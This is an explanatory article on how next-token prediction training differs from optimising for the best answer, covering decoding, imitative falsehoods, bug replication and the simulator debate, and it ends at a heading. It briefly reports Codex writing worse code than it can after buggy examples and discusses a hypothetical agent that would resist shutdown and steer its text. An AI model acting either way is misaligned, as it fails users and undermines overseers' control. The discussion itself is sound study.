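# Next-token prediction versus seeking the best token: how the training objective shapes what a language model optimises for

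## How language models are trained and how they produce text

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of existing text, adjusting it only to give higher probability to whatever the text contains next. This stage does not score continuations for being true, wise or useful. Chess programs and robot controllers, by contrast, often learn from a score for how things turned out. People now use language models for work where they want the best available answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, therefore disagree about what a text predictor optimises for and whether asking it for the best answer is enough to get it.

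### Tokens, context and the network

The pieces of text are called tokens. Before training starts, an algorithm builds the vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token and a rare name is split into several. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The vocabulary also includes punctuation marks, fragments of program code, and a special end-of-text token that marks where a document ends.

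The tokens that the network receives are its context. A model's context window is the longest context it can handle, and these windows have become very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

Almost all current models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. Each token enters as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into that list, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "I deposited money at the". Barolo gives a range of 12 to more than 100 layers. The network's weights determine how this mixing works. They are adjustable numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them.

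A language model is a function that takes a context and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a score for each word, giving 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The network outputs the whole list of probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary software pick one word from it in a separate step.

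### One step of training

Suppose the training text contains the line "So long and thanks for all the fish". The network receives "So" and computes probabilities for the next token. The next token in the text is "long", and the training program records the probability the network gave it. Then the context becomes "So long", and the program records the probability of "and". The program repeats this for each token to the end of the passage.

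At each position the program computes a loss, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next in the text. After "So long and thanks for", the next token is "all", which got 0.44, so the loss is 0.82. If the next token had been "that", which got 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. The program averages these losses over the passage. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Each step changes the network very little, and developers repeat the process over trillions of tokens.

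In this procedure, the context always comes from the recorded text. If the network puts most of its probability on "all" and the text says "the", training continues from "So long and thanks for the", and the network's prediction affects only the size of the loss. No token is picked, since the loss needs only the probability of the recorded one. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual name for this arrangement, teacher forcing. A reader who writes down odds for each word of a printed novel before uncovering it is in a similar position, because the odds don't change the text. At this stage, the network cannot steer the text towards something easier to predict or something better.

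The text a model learns to predict need not all be written by people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company trained and tested those models, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. Text written by another model is still a fixed record that a model can be trained to predict. But because training includes such text, "predicting human text" only roughly describes what a 2026 model learned to do.

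### How a model produces text

Text generation starts from a context called the prompt. The network computes its list of probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one token, appends it to the context and feeds the longer context back in. This repeats until the software picks the end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. For example, given "So long and thanks for", the software might pick "all". The network then computes new probabilities from "So long and thanks for all", and the software might pick "the". Models answer questions the same way. Given "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model puts high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the context, on "Darwin".

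So the network now runs on its own earlier output, which never happened in the training step above. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that arguments about language models often run the two procedures together, and they define each exactly. Write p for the prompt, r₁, r₂, … for the recorded response and r̂₁, r̂₂, … for the generated one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the sum, over all positions i, of

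log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁),

while generation draws each new token r̂ᵢ from

P( · | p, r̂₁ … r̂ᵢ₋₁).

P is the same function in both lines. Only the hats differ, and they mark whose tokens fill the context.

If the network's probabilities were exactly right, drawing tokens one at a time would produce whole texts with the same frequencies as the training text. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Real predictions are imperfect, and Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a familiar worry that errors accumulate. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is above 86 per cent. The estimate assumes that there is a single correct response and that no error is ever corrected, which is more realistic for a long calculation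 than for a letter to a friend. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that the worry concerns only generation. A network might have learned very good predictions and still make errors when it runs on its own output, in which case a program that checks the work and backtracks could correct them.

Most users care only about a model's final answer. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), a mathematical study of how much data these networks need, describes how current training and testing differ. In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text and every prediction is checked, whereas in testing it writes a long chain of intermediate tokens and only the final answer is marked.

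### Choosing a token from the list

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most likely one every time, which is called greedy decoding. It produces the same text on every run, and that text tends to be bland and repetitive. It also does not reliably find the most likely text as a whole. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. Two tokens can follow A, each with probability 0.5, while one token follows B with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the most likely pair starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

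The alternative is sampling, or drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen and "that" has an 8% chance. According to Jurafsky and Martin, plain sampling sometimes produces sentences that don't make sense, because a real vocabulary contains so many odd tokens that one is occasionally drawn, even though each has a tiny probability.

Temperature is a setting between these two. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, and at a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the gaps between scores widen and the likely tokens gain; above 1 the list flattens out. For the four words of the example, Jurafsky and Martin get these probabilities:

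| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature does not change the model's weights or add information about which words are good. It favours the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so if a common mistake is the most likely continuation, a low temperature produces that mistake more consistently.

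Users of the leading models often can no longer change the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that requests to Anthropic's model must either set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out.

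### Agents, policies and rewards

Defining a "best" token requires some terms from decision theory. Suppose a commuter can travel to work by bus or bicycle. The bus takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, while the bicycle always takes 25. The commuter is an agent, which means something that chooses actions based on its situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of cycling when it is dry and a 10% chance when it rains. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, here minus the minutes spent travelling. Expected reward is the average reward, weighted by the probability of each outcome, which is −26 for the bus and −25 for the bicycle.

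Under this reward, the bicycle is the best action, even though the bus is quicker on most days. If the commuter instead received one point for every arrival within 22 minutes, the bus would be best. Which action is best therefore depends on the measure of what is good. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that start from such a measure. The learner tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise the average reward.

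A language model fits most of this scheme. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the context as the situation and the next token as the action. Given "The color of the sky", the model's action might be "is", which always leads to the situation "The color of the sky is", and the next action might be "blue". The network's list of probabilities is then a policy in the exact sense of the word. The reward is missing, because a sentence about the sky comes with no score, unlike a game of Go, which ends in a win or a loss.

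A system can still learn a policy without a reward, by copying recorded choices. Sun and van der Schaar cite ALVINN, a self-driving system from the 1980s that learned by mimicking human drivers, and they class prediction training as the same kind of imitation. A newcomer to the commuter's street who learned this way would take the bus about as often as the neighbours do, regardless of travel times.

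### From base model to assistant

A network trained only on prediction is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since exam papers and quiz sheets are also text. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, called post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two parts. First, developers continue training with the same loss on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Then they use pairs of responses in which one has been marked as better, usually by people, and train the model to produce the preferred kind through reinforcement learning or a related method. Only the second part uses judgements of better and worse responses directly as a training signal.

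The assistants people use in 2026 have been through both stages. Anthropic's account of its September models describes pretraining, the usual word for the prediction stage, and then post-training, which trains the model to be an assistant that behaves in line with the company's written statement of values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, meaning to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The common remark that a chatbot "just predicts the next token" therefore describes the base model's training well but the finished product's training rather badly.

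Even for a base model, the remark describes how the network came about, not how it works internally. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point by comparing training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The essay also cites a finding by researchers at Anthropic about how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents the relevant character counts along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method that would be hard to guess from the training loss.

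That leaves three questions. What does training on recorded text push a network towards, and does the trained network itself optimise for anything? Can a prompt make the likely continuation also the best one, for instance by introducing the next passage as the words of an optimal mind? If no prompt can, do developers have to change the loss?

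## What the prediction loss rewards, and how the likely token differs from the best one

A base model learns from text in which people are often wrong. Suppose that text includes a forum where users keep asking for the capital of Australia, and half of the replies say Sydney, a common error. Another 30 per cent correctly say Canberra, and the remaining 20 per cent are some version of "not sure". For simplicity, each reply counts as one token. We can use these figures to work out which probabilities the prediction loss pushes a model towards, and how good its answers would then be.

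### Where the loss reaches its minimum

From here on, p(x) stands for the probability that token x comes next in the text, given the context, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. When the next token is x, the loss is −log q(x). This happens with probability p(x), so the expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits the expression in two:

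L(q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the text, H(p). It measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities, and changing the model doesn't affect it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text.

KL divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at z = 1. With z = q(x)/p(x),

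−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So the expected loss can't fall below H(p), and it equals H(p) only when q matches p for every token. For the forum, the best predictor gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and "not sure" 0.2, and its expected loss is 1.03. A model that gives Canberra 0.8 and the other two replies 0.1 each answers correctly far more often, but its expected loss is 1.68. The difference of 0.65 is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q). A model that put all its probability on Canberra would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to replies that people write.

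The individual training steps lead to the same result. On average over the forum, each step changes a token's score in proportion to p(x) − q(x), which has no term for whether the token correctly names Australia's capital. The average step raises Sydney's score when the model gives Sydney a probability below 0.5, lowers it when the probability is above 0.5, and leaves it unchanged at 0.5.

Real networks only approach this minimum. Most long contexts occur once in the training text, so a network must estimate p from similar contexts, and a network of limited size must also trade accuracy on some contexts for accuracy on others. The result describes where the loss would lead a model with enough data and capacity. *Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, says that training optimises GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to be realistic, and that a realistic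 continuation includes the mistakes people would probably make.

### What changes when answers earn a reward

Now give each reply a reward: 0 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0.4 for "not sure", on the view that admitting ignorance is better than misleading someone. If r(x) is the reward for reply x, a model that answers with probabilities q earns on average

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x).

Unlike the loss, this expression is linear in q. Moving one percentage point of probability from Sydney to Canberra adds 0.01 to the expected reward, whether the model gives Canberra a probability of 30 per cent or 98 per cent. The expected reward is therefore highest when all the probability is on Canberra. If two answers tied for best, any split between them would earn the same expected reward. Developers who train with a reward often add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, which stops the shift before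 it reaches certainty.

The table compares several rules for answering, starting from a model that predicts the forum perfectly. The last column treats each rule as if it were a predictor of the forum.

| How the reply is chosen | Chance of "Canberra" | Expected reward | Expected prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.09 |
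| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Most likely token (greedy) | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Best token | 1 | 1 | infinite |

Sampling from the perfect predictor gives an average score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38. Greedy decoding always produces Sydney and scores 0. Raising the temperature improves the average score here, and lowering it reduces the score, because the most likely reply is also the worst. Even choosing uniformly at random among the three replies would average 0.47, which is better than sampling from the perfect predictor. On a forum where most people knew the answer, greedy decoding would score 1.

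If a developer instead scored replies by how many forum users agreed with them, Sydney would become the best token, but the probabilities that minimise the prediction loss would not change.

The two objectives are mathematically closer than this contrast suggests. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat each token prediction as a reinforcement learning problem with one action and one reward. They show that ordinary prediction training makes the same adjustments as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, in which the recorded token earns 1 divided by the probability the model currently gives it and any other token earns 0.

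Dividing by q(x) keeps the model from settling on one answer. Averaged over the forum, the reward for a reply x is p(x)/q(x). For the model that gave Canberra 0.8, the average reward would be 0.5/0.1 = 5 for saying Sydney and only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for saying Canberra, so training would push it back towards Sydney. Once q equals p, every reply has an average reward of 1 and no shift brings any gain. If the reward for matching the recorded token were fixed at 1, the expected reward would again be linear in q, and the model would end up always giving the most common reply. A reward for matching human text therefore leads to different behaviour depending on whether it shrinks as the model grows more confident, but neither version makes Canberra the model's most likely answer.

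When an answer is longer than one token, the value of the first token depends on what follows it. Suppose a model multiplying two large numbers gets the right answer 20 per cent of the time if it starts with the correct first digit, and 90 per cent of the time if it starts with "Let", as in "Let us work this out". Then "Let" is the best first token, even though it isn't part of the right answer and would be a very unlikely first token in a collection of answer keys, which print only results.

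### Which decoding rule suits which goal

Whether to sample or use a fixed rule such as greedy decoding therefore depends on what someone wants from the text. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, proved theorems about this choice, assuming that training had succeeded completely and the model's probabilities matched those of the text. They asked which decoding rules were optimal for two goals: creative generation, where the user wants new samples of human-like language, and what they call information retrieval, where the user wants a "correct answer".

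For creative generation, they scored each decoding rule by its prediction loss over whole texts. Sampling at temperature 1 is optimal for every possible distribution of text. Any other temperature is optimal only when all texts are equally likely or only one is possible. A rule that always produces the same text has an infinite loss whenever people could have written something else, as greedy decoding does in the table.

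The ranking flips when the goal is correctness. Trauger and Tewari measured this by counting mismatches between the output and the recorded answer, either token by token, in longer runs of tokens, or over the whole text at once. Under these measures, a decoding rule with any chance of producing a suboptimal text is not optimal, which rules out ordinary sampling in nearly all cases. But no decoding rule, even a fixed one, is optimal for every distribution if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The proof uses a distribution in which every next token is equally likely. The probabilities seen along the way then don't help narrow the search, so a rule that guarantees the right answer has to check a number of texts that grows exponentially with length.

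They also tested how often greedy decoding fails on small artificial languages, with alphabets of up to eight symbols and texts up to eight symbols long. For each setting they generated 200 random languages and found the optimal text by brute force. Even in the easiest cases, with short texts and one strongly favoured symbol at most steps, about 10 per cent of the symbols chosen by greedy decoding differed from those in the optimal text. Because these are toy languages, the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence about English.

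The best output depends on how mismatches are counted. Take the earlier pair of tokens in which A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, A leads to either of two tokens with equal probability, and B leads to a third token, C, with probability 0.9. The most likely pair is B then C. But if the aim is to get as many single tokens right as possible, the best output is A then C, because A is the most likely first token and C, with probability 0.36, is the most likely second one. C never follows A, so the output with the most correct tokens on average is a sequence that never occurs.

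Trauger and Tewari also define a correct answer more narrowly than usual, by comparing the output with what the text's writers wrote. Under their correctness goal, the optimal reply on the Australian forum is Sydney, because it matches a randomly chosen user most often. Their theorems establish that a user who wants a consensus answer shouldn't sample, which is useful where the consensus is right. The theorems don't cover how to get from the consensus to the best answer.

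### When the most likely text is empty

If high probability meant high quality, a more thorough search for the most probable text should produce better text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this with machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. They took a network trained to predict German translations of English sentences and searched for its single most probable translation of each of 2,169 news sentences. There are too many possible translations to list, but adding words to a translation only lowers its probability. Their program could therefore drop any partial translation as soon as it was less probable than a complete one already found, and still be sure of finding the most probable translation.

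The network's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial translations at each step, scored 30.3. Beam search did well because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences. With a larger and better network, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 per cent of the sentences.

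An empty output can be more probable than a good translation because each added token lowers the probability of the whole. If each of 30 tokens in a good translation has probability 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty output needs only the end marker, so it is more probable even if the network gives that marker a probability of just 1 in 10,000. Greedy decoding never produces the empty output because the end marker is never the most likely first token.

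*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of this effect to label smoothing, a common modification of the prediction loss that deliberately lowers the network's confidence in each correct token by about 5 percentage points. These reductions multiply over a long sentence, and without them the network generally rates the human translation as more likely than the empty one. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect predictor can rank a useless text as most likely if the training data contains a small amount of junk. If one document in 10,000 is blank, and no particular essay makes up anywhere near that share, a perfect predictor will rank the blank document first. The paper also reports exact searches on versions of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, in which the most likely texts were still degenerate in several ways.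 When the search was restricted to texts of a given length, the most likely ones were more fluent and more on topic.

### When it is repetitive

Searching for the most likely text fails in a different way when the output is longer and open-ended. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, then OpenAI's best public model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence about a study by the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the university's name over and over. They found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable. In human writing, by contrast, the probability of each successive word jumped up and down, because people regularly choose words that are far from the most likely.

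Plain sampling turned the unicorn story into nonsense about Bolivian cattle, and Holtzman and colleagues blamed the many unlikely tokens, whose small probabilities the model overestimates. They proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. In their tests, this came closest to human text in both quality and variety. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that dropping tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur. These methods repair errors in the estimate of p, but they still keep tokens that a person might plausibly write, including Sydney.

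Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that the loss itself is to blame, not just the decoding rule, because models trained with it give repeated phrases a higher probability than they have in human text. Taken literally, this conflicts with the derivation above, which shows that a model at the minimum of the loss gives repetition exactly the probability it has in the text. Their finding is better read as applying to models that haven't reached the minimum. Such a model can have a low average loss and still make errors that matter a great deal once it runs on its own output.

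Newer models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of working on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperatures, some repeating the same passage endlessly. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses under greedy decoding, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from hardly looped. The study attributes this to small errors that are correlated from step to step, which greedy decoding amplifies and a little randomness breaks up. So imperfect models can do better with some sampling even when the goal is a single correct answer, which calls for a fixed rule in Trauger and Tewari's idealised setting.

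### Falsehoods that people repeat

Fluent false answers are a more serious form of the same gap than empty or looping texts, because they are harder to spot. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for them with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. They contrast it with GPT-3's failure to multiply 1,241 by 123, which happened because the model had not learned multiplication well enough.

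The models answered by greedy decoding, and human judges marked the answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, against 94 per cent for a human who could search the internet. Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both true and informative, while 42 per cent were informative but false, like "Sydney" in the forum example. The rest were true but uninformative.

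In most families of models, the largest were the least truthful, and the largest model of the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17 per cent lower than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless description of a mirror, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. This fits the derivation, since a larger model has a lower loss and so matches p more closely, including the superstitions in it.

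Lin and colleagues removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the remaining ones might just exploit that model's quirks. To check this, they paraphrased the questions, which hardly changed the scores. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and truthfulness on these control questions rose with model size in every family. The controls are strong evidence that odd wording was not the main cause, but they can't rule out every other weakness that grows with size, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

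The models in these tests date from 2019 to 2021, and evidence from newer base models is more mixed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at different points in the prediction stage. In one test, they gave the model easy claims with labels, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training continued, the models switched back and forth between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, so more training did not steadily improve the results.

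In another test, the prompt gave sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. OLMo3-32B, with 32 billion weights, got 81 per cent of such items right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on standard tests barely changed over the same period. Unlike in TruthfulQA, larger models gave the intended answer more often across these tests, but they showed the same switching on harder items.

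Wen and colleagues call the two behaviours "parrot" and "intelligence", and explain the switching between them as competition between shallow and general mechanisms in a network with limited capacity. The prediction loss does not distinguish the behaviours in this way. After the answers 1, 2 and 3, continuing the list with 4 and doing the subtraction are both rules that fit everything so far. Which continuation is more probable depends on what usually follows such lists in the training text, and these contexts are probably too rare for either choice to noticeably affect the average loss.

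### Bugs that breed bugs

Computer code offers a clearer test, because a program can check whether the answer works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code, and tested whether it imitates mistakes. The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, for each of 30 short programming problems. They then asked Codex to solve 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or nothing.

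Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex still did worse than with good ones. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, lack of skill alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Chen and colleagues count this as misalignment under their proposed definition, which applies when a model produces an output other than the one the user would prefer, even though it can produce the preferred output and can determine what the user wants.

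The buggy examples are evidence about the author. Suppose half of all code files come from careful programmers, who make a mistake in 5 per cent of their functions, and half from careless ones, who make a mistake in 40 per cent. After three buggy functions, the chance that the author is careless is above 99 per cent, and the probability of a bug in the next function is about 0.40. After three correct functions, that probability is only 0.12. A model whose bug rate rose from 0.12 to 0.40 would be predicting the file correctly, but a user who wanted working code would be worse off. A better predictor makes such inferences more reliably, which is one reason to expect the gap to widen with model size.

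Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that buggy prompts make the model's output worse only because they are unlike its training data. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because such bugs are common in public code.

Later studies report large effects but separate the causes less well. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) puts the bug in the unfinished program that the model has to complete. Models solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of problems when the unfinished program was clean, but only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when it contained a potential bug. Deleting the unfinished program and starting over raised the rate to between 3.9 and 9.3 per cent. But the bug makes the task harder as well as the prompt worse, because the model has to notice the flaw and work around it. Only some of the failed attempts that the researchers read look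 like the habit of continuing in the usual way, with the model carrying on as if nothing were wrong. In others, it seemed to react to the bug but couldn't get past it.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) looked at places in code where programmers tend to make mistakes. Models were about as likely to write the buggy version there as the correct one, and they were far less accurate than on normal code. Standard methods for cleaning up a model's output did not significantly reduce the errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that all models still produce some buggy code, and that relevant, correct examples in the prompt can reduce it substantially. So good examples, which helped Codex in 2021, still help programmers, though most of the models they use now have also had post-training.

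### Whether a better predictor becomes a correct one

Many people first object that this account underrates prediction. To predict the end of "Nine plus nine makes", a model has to get the sum right. To predict dates, chemical formulas or the results of a football season, it has to have learned facts about the world. They argue that a model with a low enough loss would therefore simply give correct answers.

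In much text, the likely token is also the best one, because nearly everyone writes the truth and p puts nearly all its weight on it. *Simulators* also acknowledges that many steps of prediction, such as giving the year in a timestamp, train a model to get the world right. In TruthfulQA, larger models did better on the control questions, which were ordinary trivia, but worse on the original questions, where human text often contains a misconception. If improving a predictor meant making it correct, both sets of scores should have risen.

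Predicting accurately what people will write is different from describing the world accurately. Someone who predicts what villagers will say about tomorrow's weather needs to know something about the weather, but also which villagers rely on a barometer and which on their aching knees. Better predictions match the villagers' remarks more closely, including the wrong ones. *Simulators* argues that a more intelligent predictor can still predict stupid systems. A model that could write only true sentences would be poor at predicting novels, advertising and much of social media.

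A more careful version of the objection is that sampling copies errors but greedy decoding removes them. This is true when people make different mistakes. Suppose 30 per cent of the forum's users say Canberra and the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over fourteen wrong cities, 5 per cent each. Canberra is then the most likely token, so greedy decoding scores 1, while sampling scores 0.3 on average. Individual errors cancel out in much the same way in some chess models, which can play better than the people whose games they learned from. But if 50 per cent of users say Sydney and 30 per cent say Canberra, greedy decoding always answers Sydney. Users are right 30 per cent of the time in both cases, so whether greedy decoding helps depends on how their errors are distributed.

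Learning the correct answer can even help a model predict the wrong one. The Australian question might appear in a geography textbook, where the answer is almost always Canberra, or on the forum, where it is usually Sydney. To predict well in both places, a model has to be able to produce either answer and use the context to determine which one comes next. A wrong answer when the model is continuing a forum thread is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't learned the right one, just as the bugs Codex wrote after bad examples were weak evidence that it couldn't write working code.

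## Whether the trained network is an agent, an imitator or a simulator

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a story to show that a good predictor of text has to keep track of what people want. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months. David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. An Anthropic base model completed the story from its opening words.

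The story also shows that the phrase "what the model optimises for" is ambiguous. The training program adjusted the network's weights to lower the prediction loss, which developers know because they wrote the program. David, a character in the text, is trying to get a job, and readers can see that on the page. The dispute is about whether the network itself, which takes in words and computes probabilities, is pursuing anything.

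People have described the trained network as an agent, an imitator or a simulator. An agent chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. An imitator reproduces the kind of behaviour recorded in its training data. A simulator applies a learned rule for how text continues, and agents can appear in that text much as animals appear in a universe that runs on physical laws.

### The case for "simulator"

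janus proposed the third description in *Simulators*. Since the prediction loss pushes a model to match its training text, the argument starts with what that text contains. The people in it have conflicting goals and pursue them badly, because they are tired, stuck in habits or mistaken. Many tokens aren't part of anyone's attempt to achieve something. No single goal summarises such data well, so a network that acted on one goal everywhere would predict it poorly.

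During generation, software feeds the network's output back in, and the resulting text may describe several people with opposed aims, or no people at all. The network supplies the rule by which each moment follows from the last, and janus compares this rule to the laws of physics. If a student fails an exam, the failure reflects the student's knowledge, even though the laws of physics governed the movement of the pen. In the same way, janus argues, the knowledge and aims in a generated text belong to the characters. In this account, the network is the simulator, and the characters and processes in its text are simulacra.

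In a chess program trained by reinforcement learning, the policy and the player are the same thing, but a language model's network is distinct from the characters it writes. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and the same network can write a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall.

janus uses this picture to derive the prediction orthogonality thesis, which is that a model whose objective is prediction can portray agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The name comes from the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in AI alignment that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If agents with any such combination are possible and a good enough predictor can predict them, then it can also portray them. For example, a model that can continue a grandmaster's chess game can also continue a beginner's, including the blunders.

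The thesis concerns the range of characters a model can portray. It doesn't establish which character a given prompt will produce, or whether the network also has goals of its own. In practice, it means that reducing the loss doesn't necessarily make the network or its characters better at achieving goals.

janus considers "imitator" too weak a word. Behavioural cloning, the technical term for learning by copying, usually means copying a single demonstrator, and most of the prompts that people give a model appear nowhere in its training text. A base model can write an argument between a medieval abbot and a bitcoin trader, which nobody ever recorded. Whether to call this simulation or a very flexible kind of imitation is partly a matter of taste. The choice between "simulator" and "agent" matters more, because the two lead to different expectations about what a model will do.

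### Why prediction training does not reward steering

The writer Gwern has said that people who use GPT long enough begin to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus objects that an agent that cared about predicting text would have reasons to make the text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist being shut down. Base training doesn't encourage any of this, because under teacher forcing the network's guesses never enter the text it has to predict.

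Suppose developers instead let the model write the text and scored it on how well it predicted its own words. The expected loss at each step would be −Σ q(x) log q(x), the entropy of the model's predictions. This is zero when the model gives one word a probability of 1, so a model trained this way could reach a perfect score by repeating the word "rain".

The argument covers a single training run on fixed text. Text that models write reaches the web and the training data of later models, so one model's output can change what later models are trained to predict. But the training program never traces this influence back to the network that wrote the text, so it can't reward that network for it.

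Even if training doesn't reward steering, a network could still learn to steer as a by-product of something else. janus accepts this and applies the simulator description only insofar as the network is "inner-aligned", meaning that what it has learned to do is the task set by its training objective. If the network isn't inner-aligned, janus adds, the prediction orthogonality thesis may fail too.

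### Preparing for later tokens

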